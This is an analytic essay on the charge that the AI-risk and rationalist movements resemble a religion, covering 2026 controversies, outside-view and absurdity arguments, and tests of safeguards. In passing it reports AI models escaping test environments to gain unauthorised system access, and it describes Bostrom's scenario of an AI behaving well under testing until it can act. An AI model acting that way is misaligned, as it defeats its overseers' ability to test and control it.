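# How rationalists and AI safety researchers have answered the charge that their movement is a religion

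## The charge, the people it is made against, and how to tell a real safeguard from a show of one

For about three decades, some people have warned that machines will surpass human intelligence, and that this could end human life or transform it beyond recognition. For much of that time, others have called this a religion, with a last judgement, a god in a machine and a promise of eternal life, and have said that its believers form something like a cult. Members of the movement have replied at length, with both arguments and safeguards. The safeguards are norms or practices, such as scoring predictions or inviting criticism, that members say protect them from believing as a sect does.

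The rationalists at the centre of the dispute are a community that grew from 2006 around two blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. Their founding figure is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher. *Rationalists* (Kleske, 2026), a hostile primer on the movement, traces it back to SL4, a mailing list Yudkowsky started in 2001 to discuss superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The rationalists' stated aim was to think better. They hoped to use probability theory to correct the systematic errors in human judgement that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had documented. In their view, people should hold beliefs with degrees of confidence and revise these by a fixed rule, Bayes' theorem, as evidence comes in. Yudkowsky taught this in blog essays and in a 660,000-word fan novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. He also wanted to stop AI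 from destroying humanity. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded in 2000 under another name, works on this problem. In 2025 he and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, stated their view in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, sets out the main steps of the short argument behind that title but rejects its conclusion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom holds that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very capable system could pursue any aim, including a bad one. He adds that almost any aim, pursued hard enough, gives a system reason to gather resources and remove whatever stands in its way. An AI much more capable than people, with the wrong aim, would then push people aside. Many in the community also claim that once AI does the work of AI research, each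 system will help build a better successor, and humans will lose the ability to follow what is happening.

Effective altruism, a neighbouring movement, brought money and recruits. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, dates it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the most effective charities. Typical early causes were malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, recounts that AI safety later became a major cause, especially among longtermists, who give great weight to protecting future generations. Open Philanthropy, a funder with ties to the movement and now called Coefficient Giving, reportedly gave $30 million in 2017 to OpenAI, which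 later made ChatGPT. Many effective altruists have taken jobs at OpenAI and its rivals Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often to work on safety.

Rationalists and effective altruists are only some of the researchers, funders and advocates who work to prevent an AI catastrophe. This AI safety community is now much larger than the readership of LessWrong. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of AI laboratories endorsed finding ways to pace the development of the most advanced systems. Critics often extend a charge against rationalists and effective altruists to the whole community, but an accusation that fits a shared house in Berkeley may not fit an engineer in London who has never read Yudkowsky.

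### From "the Rapture of the Nerds" to September 2026

The charge began as a joke about optimists. In 1993 the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued that people would create superhuman intelligence within about thirty years and so bring on a Singularity, a point after which change becomes too fast or too strange to predict. The futurist Ray Kurzweil later put the date at 2045 and promised that humans would become immortal and eventually merge into God. One critic called this "the Rapture of the Nerds", after the belief of some Christians that Christ will lift the faithful bodily into heaven. In *The Singularity is Nigh!*, a 2023 essay for *The Economist*, the political scientist Farrell repeats the phrase without naming the critic and extends the comparison to people who fear the Singularity. He likens rationalist debates about godlike intelligences to medieval disputes over the nature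 of angels. His sharpest example is Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future AI tortures everyone who knew it was possible but did not devote themselves to building it. Farrell reads it as a modern version of Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving is so large.

By then people were using the word "cult" to attack their opponents in an argument about regulation. In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen accused the AI-risk "cult" of holding back a splendid future. Farrell made the same charge against Andreessen, whose own "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published that October, contains the words "we believe" 113 times and a list of patron saints. If a critic can find a creed on both sides of the dispute, we learn more about the style of Silicon Valley than about which side is right.

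The accusation reached a mass audience three years later. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on 8 September 2026 that he was resigning from Anthropic, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". That summer both had disclosed that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, including Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) quotes his reply, "We really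 do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Hubinger put the chance of that within ten years at more than 10%. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

Much of the reaction accused the people raising the alarm of fraud. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reported that on 14 September President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax". His adviser David Sacks and Sacks's podcast co-hosts had already suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop", and Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, used nearly the same word. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". The fraud accusation appeared alongside the religion charge, although the two are hard to reconcile, since a zealot believes the story and a hoaxer does not. Johnston, who writes against the backlash, collected over 10,000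 tweets from the weeks around the resignation and sorted them into nine lines of attack. One was that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", and all nine spiked immediately after Coxon's posts. Johnston found the tweets by keyword search and then concentrated on the accounts that pushed these themes, so the count is good evidence of timing but poor evidence of how widely the public shared the view.

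Longer essays followed, and they disagreed about who was in the cult. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, published on 17 September, mainly targets the billionaires trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people in every area. In her account, believers expect all-knowing synthetic beings, hope to upload their minds and merge with them, and would replace democracy with rule by oligarchs. She adopts a list of beliefs, including rationalism and effective altruism, that the industry critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres call the TESCREAL bundle. This groups Yudkowsky, who wants AGI development to stop, with an investor who wants it to go faster. The grouping is defensible if a cult is defined by a shared picture of the future, but much less so if the complaint concerns what the members are trying to do.

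In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in *Prospect* on 7 October, the science writer Ball calls the extinction story one that the AI industry has imposed on everyone else. He argues that companies have cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose creations are beyond ordinary understanding, and have done it so well that "they now seem to believe this myth themselves". This joins the two accusations, since it implies that what began as salesmanship has become faith. Ball says outright that the real counter-argument is about the framing, not the probabilities. He therefore gives readers a reason to ask where Hubinger's 10% came from, but doesn't help them decide whether 1% or 30% would be a better estimate.

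### Three charges under one name

"It's a religion" can mean three things, and critics seldom say which they mean.

The first concerns what rationalists believe. Johnson (2026), in *Effective Altruism, AI, and Heresy*, calls them "an eschatological movement centered on the millenarian arrival of a Machine God". Eschatology is doctrine about the end of the world, and millenarians expect a new age to replace the present one, usually soon. On this view, the belief follows an old story, with an apocalypse, a saviour (aligned AI, or the few people who can align it) and, for the hopeful, immortality. A rationalist can answer that nothing in Bostrom's argument is supernatural. Its premises are about machines, and Hubinger gave its conclusion a probability and a ten-year period, which few religious prophecies have.

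Even if that answer succeeds, it does not address the complaint about group behaviour, which is that members defer to a leader, are too involved in one another's lives and unite against outsiders. Gyges (2026) makes this complaint in its crudest form in *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*, a polemic whose allegations about individuals are unproven. Gyges also reproduces a September exchange in which an OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon criticises the group while objecting little, if at all, to the content of its beliefs. Roon mocks the circle around Yudkowsky as a sex cult, but also calls Yudkowsky one of the century's most powerful philosophers and says he takes him "quite seriously". Critics of the group can also cite more serious material than gossip, including a splinter sect whose members Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, links to six deaths.

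Likewise, answering the charge against the group does not answer the charge against the content of its beliefs. Geoffrey Hinton won a Nobel prize for his work in developing AI, and he owes his standing to that research, not to LessWrong. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and on the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September he called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable". An account of Berkeley households does not explain his opinion, or the *Politico* poll, cited by Forlini, in which 63% of Americans said AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. But Hinton's opinion is still a belief about the possible end of the world, and a critic of its content can call it apocalyptic whoever holds it. Pointing out that many people share the belief does not answer that critic either, since the major religions also have many believers.

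The remaining charge is that people believe because the belief gives them a purpose, a calling or a place among the elect, and that the evidence comes afterwards. Goertzel makes this charge against Coxon, writing that he "was an EA before he was a hands-on AI researcher" and saw whatever he saw inside the companies through that lens. The AI researcher Lambert (2026) offers a milder version in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*. He considers Coxon sincere and thinks the chance of complete extinction is too low to be worth discussing, and he reports a common view among his friends outside OpenAI and Anthropic that people at the labs "operate with a religious energy". Coxon could answer Goertzel by showing that he did not hold his view until he watched large models being trained. That would clear his motives, but it would not make his prediction less apocalyptic or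 change life in the Berkeley group houses.

### Four tests for a safeguard

Members of the community know most of these complaints and have built habits to address them. But a real safeguard and one kept for show can look alike to outsiders, and sometimes to members too. Similarly, if a bank suspects that a furniture maker's profits aren't real, the firm's announcement that it has audited itself and found everything in order shouldn't settle the bank's doubts.

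**Could it have come out against the belief?** If the finance director picks the invoices, checks them and decides whether to publish, a clean report was coming whatever the books contained. Bayes' theorem makes the point exact:

odds that the books are sound, after a clean report = odds before × (chance of a clean report if they are sound ÷ chance of a clean report if they are not)

Suppose the bank is 80% confident that the books are sound, which is odds of 4 to 1. An outside auditor passes 95% of sound books and 20% of unsound ones, so a pass multiplies the odds by 4.75, to 19 to 1, and raises the bank's confidence to 95%. The finance director passes all sound books and 95% of unsound ones, so a pass multiplies the odds by about 1.05 and raises confidence only from 80% to 81%. The director's report is very weak evidence that the books are sound, even if the director is honest about every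 invoice.

**Did it change anyone's belief or conduct?** An audit that finds £40,000 missing should lead someone to correct the accounts or replace the cashier. If the firm files the finding and does nothing, the audit was only a show of checking. A single clean audit need not change anything, but a long run of audits that never altered a figure is a bad sign, because few firms keep faultless books.

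**Can an outsider check it?** The bank needs the ledgers and the statements, or an auditor who has seen them and does not depend on the firm for income. Without either, only the people who ran an internal audit can learn from it, however rigorous it was. Duncan makes this criticism of AI safety as a whole, because the community's alumni are now asking for the public's trust.

**Does it bear on the disputed claim, or only on easier ones?** The firm may invite the country's best accountants to count the petty cash. Their count could reveal a shortage, lead to a new lock on the drawer, and be repeated by anyone, but it would not address the bank's worry, which was whether the firm's largest customer exists. This is the easiest of the four tests to overlook because a good result on a simple question seems like a reason to trust the answer to a hard one, even though a person can forecast elections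 well and be badly wrong about human extinction.

Failing some tests is worse than failing others. A safeguard that could only have favoured the belief is no evidence for it, however public and energetic the safeguard is. A safeguard that outsiders cannot check may still be good evidence for insiders, but they should not expect it to persuade anyone else.

Coxon's resignation gives mixed results on these tests. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity vested, and so had nothing to gain by talking up the company's value. This is respectable evidence against greed, since a man out for money would probably have waited the two months. Outsiders can check it in part, because Anthropic would know if the dates Coxon gave were false. But the evidence is incomplete, since he still holds equity in OpenAI. It also fails the fourth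 test as an answer to the religion charge. People who call the movement a religion don't doubt that its members would make sacrifices for it, and the lost shares have no bearing on whether AI will kill anyone.

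## The answer that the label does not matter: essays on whether the Singularity is a religion

Rationalists have long said that the religion charge, too, has no bearing on how dangerous AI is. Even if the critic is right about every likeness, somebody could still build a machine that kills everyone. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. "Religion" has no agreed boundary, so a determined critic can fit the word to almost any group of people who care about something.
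2. Even a close likeness does not make a belief false. If there is no God, the existence of priests and scriptures is not the reason.
3. Calling a belief religious therefore adds only a hint that its holders lack evidence. A critic who thinks they lack it should say so and show it.
4. What remains is to ask whether the prediction is plausible, and what would follow if it came true.

The plainest version of this answer is in a short 2011 LessWrong post, *The Singularity as Religion (yes/no links)*. Its author thought it "not worth much to argue over the boundaries" of a word as vague as "religion", and wanted readers to ask about plausibility and consequences instead. The rest of the post linked to essays on both sides, and the real argument took place in the comments. "Rapture of the Nerds, Not", for the "no" side, was by Steven Kaas. *Steven Kaas*, a community reference page, credits him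 with the blog Black Belt Bayesian and many epigrams.

### Ten parallels and a round of golf

One commenter, a devout believer writing from a Latter-day Saint perspective, found the links unhelpful and set out the case in full. The commenter argued that transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to escape ageing and other human limits, was "a standard Abrahamic religion in form" as LessWrong's members expressed it, and gave ten parallels as evidence. The fullest reply came from a regular who doubted most transhumanist claims but also rejected the comparison.

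| Alleged parallel | The list-maker's evidence | Replies in the thread |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An elect | Members think they alone are rational enough to see the truth, and some would keep it from others | Every movement thinks it has noticed something that others missed |
| 2. A god | They expect to build a "Friendly AI" that takes God's place | Nobody intends to worship it |
| 3. Resurrection | Cryonics: freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them | Even some advocates give it a low chance of working |
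| 4. Immortality | Medicine will extend life indefinitely | The claim is only that life expectancy could rise faster than people age |
| 5. Eternal life | People will copy their minds into computers and so survive accidents | This follows if current brain science is right and a working copy counts as the same person |
| 6. Union with God | People may merge with the AI | The AI is still not a deity |
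| 7. Heretics | Members assume that anyone who disagrees is less rational | The replier had over 4,000 points from readers' votes, and had won approval for posts attacking cryonics and the idea of a sudden AI takeoff |
| 8. Sacred symbols | Cryonics customers wear tags | The tags instruct medical staff, as allergy bracelets do |
| 9. A messiah | The Singularity | Most LessWrong members who take it seriously think it will probably be very bad |
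| 10. Scripture | The Sequences, Yudkowsky's collected essays | Readers often tell Yudkowsky he is wrong, and many reject his views on quantum mechanics and ethics |

The list-maker thought that only the replies about heretics and scripture answered the argument. That seems right, because both concern how members behave, and evidence could have contradicted both. If the forum punished dissent, the votes would have shown it, though votes on technical posts are poor evidence of how members treat someone who leaves. The reply about the messiah is weaker than it looks, because a movement that expects catastrophe still expects the world to end, even if what it awaits is closer to the Last Judgement than the Rapture.

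Another commenter pointed out that professional golfers meet four of the ten criteria. They think themselves an elect, mock anyone who would use a nine-iron on the green, carry special equipment, and expel people who defy a rulebook from St Andrews. The joke shows that those four features are not unique to religion. But the same commenter admitted that the other six are "unusual beliefs among secular groups" and need a separate justification. Those six include the god, the messiah and the resurrection, which are what led people to talk of a Rapture in the first place.

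Someone else offered to accept the whole list and asked why it should matter. The list-maker named four consequences. Transhumanists would lose their standing to call other religions unenlightened, and their claim to be more rational than believers would be in doubt. They should recognise that their beliefs bias how they judge other people's abilities, and public schools should not teach their ideas. The regular answered that a definition this loose would also include organised sport, and that the only practical result would be to make Yudkowsky eligible for a tax allowance on clergy housing. This answers the point about schools but not the one about bias, which is serious and doesn't depend on calling transhumanism a religion.

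The dispute over the label ended with a comparison to Confucianism. The list-maker proposed that if Confucianism was a religion, so was transhumanism, then conceded when the regular judged that Confucianism generally wasn't one. Whether Confucianism is a religion has no bearing on how dangerous AI is, so the episode tends to support the original post.

### A better question, and a hasty answer to it

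Singularity 2045 was a Facebook page whose members were supposed to send out "Singularity messages" every month at 20:45. One LessWrong commenter thought its members were behaving very religiously, and was alarmed that two well-known transhumanists, Michael Anissimov and Aubrey de Grey, were listed as administrators. Others explained that the page's founder could simply have given them the title.

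In *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?*, Singularity Utopia (2011), a writer for a website of the same name, stated the label argument crisply. A cheetah and a car are both fast, but that does not make the car a cheetah, and a technological utopia may likewise be heavenly without being heaven. The logic is fine, yet the writer also looked forward to the end of superstition, and the website's stated goal was to make the Singularity come sooner. A flying-saucer sect could make the same argument by telling critics to ignore its religious trappings and look at the evidence for the saucer, so making the argument is no sign that a group is healthy.

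A different commenter in the 2011 thread asked whether the Singularity hypothesis shares enough with religious hypotheses that organisations devoted to it run a significant risk of acting like religious organisations. This is a much better question than whether the label fits, because somebody could investigate it. The commenter answered "Not especially". The commenter expected the movement to attract some people who would otherwise have joined a religion, but thought this was tolerable "as long as we're careful to distinguish between reasoning and confabulating", and that the question did not deserve much energy.

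That was too quick, because people who confabulate, inventing reasons for what they already believe, usually think they are reasoning. Resolving to be careful therefore protects only those who need it least. Another participant was less comfortable, and wrote that "quite a few Singularity believers are cult material". A third pointed out that the label did practical harm whether or not it was accurate. If the public came to associate technological risk with crackpots, influential people would avoid the subject however good the case was.

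Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of the community's most widely read bloggers, made more progress on the same problem in Slate Star Codex's *Is Everything A Religion?* (2015). The essay begins by attacking the label. Alexander had seen people call environmentalism, transhumanism, Apple and the UNIX operating system religions, so he applied the label to the least religious thing he could think of, not stepping in front of buses. He found a commandment, a ritual (looking both ways), priests (crossing guards) and a terrible punishment for sinners. The same method can turn any well-known figure into a guru, any book into a scripture and any worry about the future into an eschatology.

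Then Alexander decides that this "goes just a little too far". Communists who sacrifice animals to statues of Mao are doing more than following a well-known leader. Environmentalism also seems to him more religious than gun control, because people build their lives around it. They choose their friends and their art by it, and a wedding guest might praise the couple's shared passion for it. He calls this a community, whereas Yudkowsky had written that every cause wants to be a cult. He grants that communities are dangerous because members take evidence against the core belief as an attack on themselves. They therefore risk becoming "mind-killed", the rationalist term for being unable to think straight about a subject because it has become a matter of sides. He doesn't think this differs much from what happens to religious fanatics.

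Alexander thus concedes most of the charge about group behaviour, but he objects to the word "religion" because it also implies magical thinking and blind faith. He would rather people said "belief-based community". A critic can accept that term and still make the same complaint. Cannon (2011), writing as president of the Mormon Transhumanist Association in *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology*, agrees that the Singularity is not in itself a religion but, by contrast, does not find the comparison insulting. He calls himself religious but speaks against blind faith, and he expects religious language to motivate people better than secular language does.

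LessWrong users have continued to use Alexander's examples. In a later exchange, *Is Rationalism a Religion*, one participant suggested that a movement proves its critics right if it needs thousand-word denials, and another replied by quoting Alexander's opening list. Such denials aren't evidence either way by the test that rationalists themselves recommend, because an accused group will write them whether the accusation is true or false.

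### When resemblance is evidence

Resembling a religion is not by itself a reason to reject a belief, but it becomes one if similar beliefs have nearly always turned out false. A LessWrong user called taw made this argument using the "outside view", a forecasting method that estimates a probability from how similar cases, the reference class, turned out. Taw put the Singularity in the reference class of beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, and said those beliefs had a success rate of 0%.

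Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, replied that the outside view earned its reputation in experiments where new cases closely resembled past ones. Japanese students, for example, expected to finish an essay ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When researchers asked when they had finished similar work in the past, they said one day before. In Yudkowsky's image, each new essay is another ball from a barrel that has already yielded many similar balls, so a forecaster should ignore the student's plans and trust the record. He argued that the arrival of self-improving AI differs from any earlier event more than one student's essay differs from the next.

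Yudkowsky also showed that the result depends on which reference class is chosen. The economist Robin Hanson, a fellow blogger at Overcoming Bias, had proposed the great accelerations in history as the class. Animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the population of human hunters every 230,000 years, that of farmers every 860 years, and the industrial economy, recently, every 15 years. Hanson extrapolated to a next phase in which the economy doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky called this game "reference class tennis". He said that if he had to play, he would choose the origin of life and the arrival of human design, and conclude that anyone who expects continuity will look "pathetically overconservative". He preferred to reason about causes, though he accepted that this yields only weak and vague predictions.

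Hanson objected in the comments that he had never tried to end the conversation. He said that all reasoning uses abstractions, and that Yudkowsky should examine how well earlier thinkers had done with "intelligence" and "self-improving". This was a fair demand, because reasoning about causes also requires trusting that one has picked the right concepts. In an earlier mailing-list exchange, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (Hanson, 2005) had suggested an ingenious reference class, which was to take every prediction of an event said to be unlike anything before it and count how many came true. Yudkowsky answered that Hanson had chosen the class with a good idea of what it would show, and might as well have chosen predictions by people whose names end in N. Hanson replied that even a crude outside view usually improves on the inside view, but he did not supply the count.

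Suppose such a count found 98 prophecies of a new world, all of them failures. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a chance from a run of outcomes, would give the next prophecy a probability of (0 + 1) ÷ (98 + 2), or 1%, which is odds of 1 to 99. Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance that AI kills everyone is odds of 1 to 9. To get from the first figure to the second, a believer needs evidence that is eleven times as likely if the prediction is true as if it is false. So taw's class cannot justify an estimate of zero, but believers may need a good deal of specific evidence to overcome it. Even this is generous to taw in one respect, because nobody will ever record a correct prediction of human extinction. Such predictions would all be recorded as failures however great the danger.

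Yudkowsky was right, then, that the outside view should not stop the argument, but wrong if he meant that it should not affect where the argument starts. *You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class*, a LessWrong post from August 2025, takes his side, arguing that historical base rates for what one person can achieve no longer apply once AI models can draft an academic paper or prove a lemma. The members of taw's reference class also said that the old rules no longer applied. AI's progress is real evidence for one premise of the AI-risk argument, that machines will become extremely capable, but much weaker evidence for the premise that they will turn on us.

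### The charge that belief in the Singularity rests on faith

In 2011 the critics Bringsjord and Bringsjord did roughly what the insiders asked. In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, they examined the grounds for the belief before concluding that it was religious. They start from propositions that are "weighty and unseen", meaning that they concern something momentous that nobody can yet observe, such as the existence of God or a Singularity within a century. They distinguish three bases for believing such a proposition. Rationalists, in the philosophical sense, demand a proof or at least an evident argument. Empiricists demand direct perception of the being or event itself. Fideists hold that one ought to believe with no evidence, or even against it. The Bringsjords find that the abstract arguments for the Singularity fail and that the observable facts count against it, because "a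 sharp toddler of today makes a mockery" of any machine that tries to converse. They conclude that believers must be fideists and that their religious view is "of the lowest order", below that of Descartes or Leibniz, who thought that faith needed reasons.

LessWrong readers quickly found the flaw in this argument. In a thread about *Federov's Rapture*, an essay by the novelist Charlie Stross, one reader noted that a fideist believes evidence is unnecessary. Most people who expect a Singularity think that evidence is necessary and that they have it, so "the worst they can be is wrong". Another said that if the Bringsjords thought the Singularity improbable, they should argue that. One reply defended the principle of judging ideas on their merits poorly, by calling Selmer Bringsjord "a complete joke" because of an unrelated argument he had made about soap films and a famous problem in computer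 science.

The scheme also works poorly for forecasts. Nobody can directly perceive an event that has not happened, and few predictions in science or engineering come with a proof. A geologist who warns of an earthquake has only measurements and a theory that has worked before.

The comparison with toddlers has aged worst. Machines now converse far better than any small child, and if their failure to do so counted against the Singularity in 2011, their success must count for it now. In *The Singularity Cult*, the science writer Horgan describes making a similar adjustment. He had treated the Singularity as a joke and a harmless cult for technologists, but seventeen years later he took it seriously, partly because ChatGPT had surprised him. This supports the insiders, since evidence did arrive on the question they wanted people to ask, and it helped persuade someone who had preferred the label.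 It could not have persuaded him completely, because a machine can talk well without setting off an intelligence explosion, let alone killing anyone.

### Believers' motives and outsiders' doubts

Wesley J. Smith, in First Things' *The Rapture and the Singularity Have Much in Common* (2011), listed similarities much like those on LessWrong and applied the same verse from the Letter to the Hebrews that the Bringsjords use, on faith as the evidence of things not seen. But he also asked whether "the same impetuses" were at work in both beliefs, a question about motive that the four-step argument does not address. Yudkowsky took up motive elsewhere, in "Is Humanism a Religion-Substitute?" Stross raised a similar point by tracing modern Singularity thinking to Nikolai Fyodorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox librarian. LessWrong commenters called this guilt by association, and one asked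 whether all geometers must be vegetarians because Pythagoras was one.

The point that a movement can resemble a religion and still be right can't be refuted. But anyone who distrusts Pythagoras can check the proofs in geometry. The case for AI catastrophe has many contestable steps, and most people who hear it have to rely partly on the judgement of those who have studied it.

Some comparisons with religion also concern the movement's reasoning, which insiders agree critics should examine. In *Why AI doomsayers are like sceptical theists and why it matters*, the philosopher John Danaher argues that Bostrom defends the credibility of AI risk with a kind of argument that some theologians use. Sceptical theists say that our failure to see a good reason for some terrible suffering is no evidence that God lacks one, because God's reasons may be beyond us. The clearest parallel is Bostrom's warning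 that an AI might behave well under testing because it is waiting until it is strong enough to act. If so, its good behaviour seems to be no evidence that it is safe. Danaher thinks the analogy could either show that the doomsayers' position is absurd or give people another reason to join them.

If the news in 2026 that AI models had broken out of their testing environments made catastrophe more probable, then by Bayes' theorem a year of testing without any escapes should have made it less probable, if only slightly. A believer who accepts the first inference but rejects the second reasons in a way that lets no test count against the belief, which is a fault whether or not anyone calls it religious.

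The label argument is least helpful to people who cannot follow the technical case. A senator who must vote on Sanders's proposed pause could be told to ignore the label and ask whether the hypothesis is plausible. That is good advice, but she can't follow it alone. She might fall back on how strange the prediction sounds, which is the absurdity heuristic, or she might rely on the testimony of people like Hubinger and Hinton. The value of that testimony depends on whether such people would say much the same if the danger were small. They might, if their friends, work and sense of purpose all depended on the danger. To find out, she has to ask about the group and its motives after all.

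## The argument that absurdity is a poor guide to the future

Many people dismiss the prediction because it sounds too strange to be worth examining, so they never ask about the group making it. Rationalists answered this objection long before machines could hold a conversation. In *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, Yudkowsky (2007) tried to work out what people are thinking when they say "Absurd!", and when they should trust that reaction.

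The essay starts from what psychologists call the representativeness heuristic, which is judging how probable something is by how typical it looks. The absurdity heuristic is the reverse, judging an event less probable the less it resembles what a situation usually produces. Yudkowsky's examples are an egg unscrambling itself, water flowing upward, dead people coming back to life and machines thinking. Nineteen years later, machines thinking is the only one of these that no longer sounds absurd.

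Yudkowsky also suspected that people react more harshly to an absurd claim when it is part of a plan or suggests cheating. They might find a stranger odd for saying he saw a little blue man in the street, but they would be ruder if he asked for their wallet and promised that a little blue man would bring them a pot of gold in return. Yudkowsky thought that forecasts of future technology often met this harsher reaction. The reaction is often sensible, because someone who uses a strange story to ask for money has a reason to make it up, and organisations that warn of AI catastrophe do ask for money, as well as for laws.

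A rule of thumb can be useful and still have exceptions. Nearly everything falls when you let go of it, but a helium balloon rises. Yudkowsky named three situations in which the absurdity heuristic misleads people:

1. A known law overrides appearances. Anyone who can calculate how fast the balloon will rise should believe the calculation, however wrong it feels. In 1913 the radio pioneer Lee de Forest faced an accusation of fraud for selling shares on the promise that radio would carry voices across the Atlantic "before many years".
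2. Abstract evidence overrides appearances. Yudkowsky's example was studies that find no health benefit from extra spending on medicine, which people reject because everyone knows that medicine cures. Researchers still argue about those studies, so this exception is only as good as the evidence behind it.
3. The appearances themselves don't last. Over fifty years the world changes so much on the surface that the future usually looks absurd to people in the present.

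He did not mean that anything could happen. As far as he knew, none of the twentieth century's surprises broke the law of conservation of energy, which physicists knew in 1850. A commenter replied that nuclear reactions break the 1850 version, and that physicists kept the law by counting mass as a form of energy. A Victorian who relied on the deepest laws known at the time would still have ruled out turning one element into another.

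Only the third situation plainly covers AI catastrophe. Nobody has an equation for an AI takeover as they do for a balloon, and the two sides disagree about whether the abstract evidence is good enough to override an impression of absurdity. The third situation only removes an objection. If a prediction's strangeness is no guide to whether it will come true by 2060, then it counts neither for nor against the prediction.

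### Worse than "I don't know"?

Yudkowsky's boldest claim was that, over the last few centuries, the absurdity heuristic "has done worse than maximum entropy". A maximum-entropy forecast assumes as little as possible, which on a yes/no question means saying 50%. If he was right, people who dismissed absurd-sounding futures would have done better to say "I don't know". He gave no figures, but we can work out what figures he would need.

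The logarithmic score is a standard way to mark forecasts. The penalty on each question is −log₂(p), where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever then happened. Someone who always says 50% pays a penalty of exactly 1 every time. Suppose that calling something absurd means giving it a 1% chance. If it doesn't happen, the penalty is −log₂(0.99), or 0.0145. If it does, the penalty is −log₂(0.01), or 6.64. When a fraction f of absurd-sounding things happen, the average penalty is

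6.64 × f + 0.0145 × (1 − f)

This equals 1 when f = (1 − 0.0145) ÷ (6.64 − 0.0145), which is about 0.149. So a person who says "absurd" and means 1% does worse than a person who says "I don't know" only if more than about 15% of absurd-sounding things come true. The threshold is lower for people who mean something stronger by the word:

| What "absurd" means | Penalty if it doesn't happen | Penalty if it happens | Share that must happen before "I don't know" does better |
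|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0145 | 6.64 | about 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.0014 | 9.97 | about 10% |
| One in a million | 0.0000014 | 19.93 | about 5% |

Commenters under the essay doubted that history had met these high thresholds. One quoted the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that people laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers, but also at Bozo the Clown. Another complained that Yudkowsky was drawing on "a highly self-selected sample", since people remember the absurd things that happened, such as powered flight, far better than the ones that didn't. The same commenter recalled a list of predictions from 1900 of which perhaps half had come true, or nearly. But that doesn't settle the matter either, because people mostly publish predictions they find likely.

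Nobody in the thread counted, and Hanson never supplied his count of predictions of unprecedented events. The answer would also depend heavily on which predictions were counted. If they included every absurd thing that anyone could predict, almost none would come true, and the absurdity heuristic would almost always be right. Yudkowsky's claim could be true only of a narrower set, perhaps the technologies that serious engineers proposed and serious people laughed at, but he does not specify the set in the essay.

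A weaker claim survives, which is that someone who dismisses absurd-sounding predictions can do worse than someone who gives them a modest probability. Suppose that 10% of absurd-sounding things happen. A person who says 1% then has an average penalty of 0.68, which is lower than the 1 for "I don't know" but higher than the 0.47 for somebody who says 10%. One commenter made roughly this point in Yudkowsky's defence, saying that a person who calls things absurd is making very strong bets and needs to lose only a few of them to do badly. Another commenter said that "absurd" can mean either that a claim sounds implausible, which may be a reason to lower its probability somewhat, or that it is almost certainly false. The commenter thought that sounding implausible could never be enough on its own to show that a claim about the distant future is almost certainly false. That seems right, and it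 is a more useful lesson than the one about maximum entropy.

### Alexander's second thoughts

Scott Alexander at first took Yudkowsky's side. In a 2009 LessWrong post about talking snakes, he described a conversation in a Cairo café with a young Muslim woman who had asked why he was an atheist. She was relieved when he mentioned contradictions in the holy books, because she had been afraid he was one of those people who think monkeys turn into humans. He admitted that he more or less believed that. She told him that no book could persuade her of it, and suggested that atheists accept absurdities because they are too proud to accept God.

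Alexander saw no difference between her reasoning and that of the comedian Bill Maher, who had mocked Christians for believing in a talking snake. Both had heard something that sounded crazy, declined to read the literature defending it, and attributed its popularity to the believers' biases. Alexander's rule was that if many intelligent people believe something, you should study it before you reject it. The rule supports studying AI risk, but it equally supports studying Islam and Christianity, so it doesn't distinguish the rationalist movement from a religion. Commenters objected that the two cases differed because many Christians do believe in the snake, while no biologist thinks that a monkey gave birth to a human. One suggested checking that people actually hold a belief before calling it absurd.

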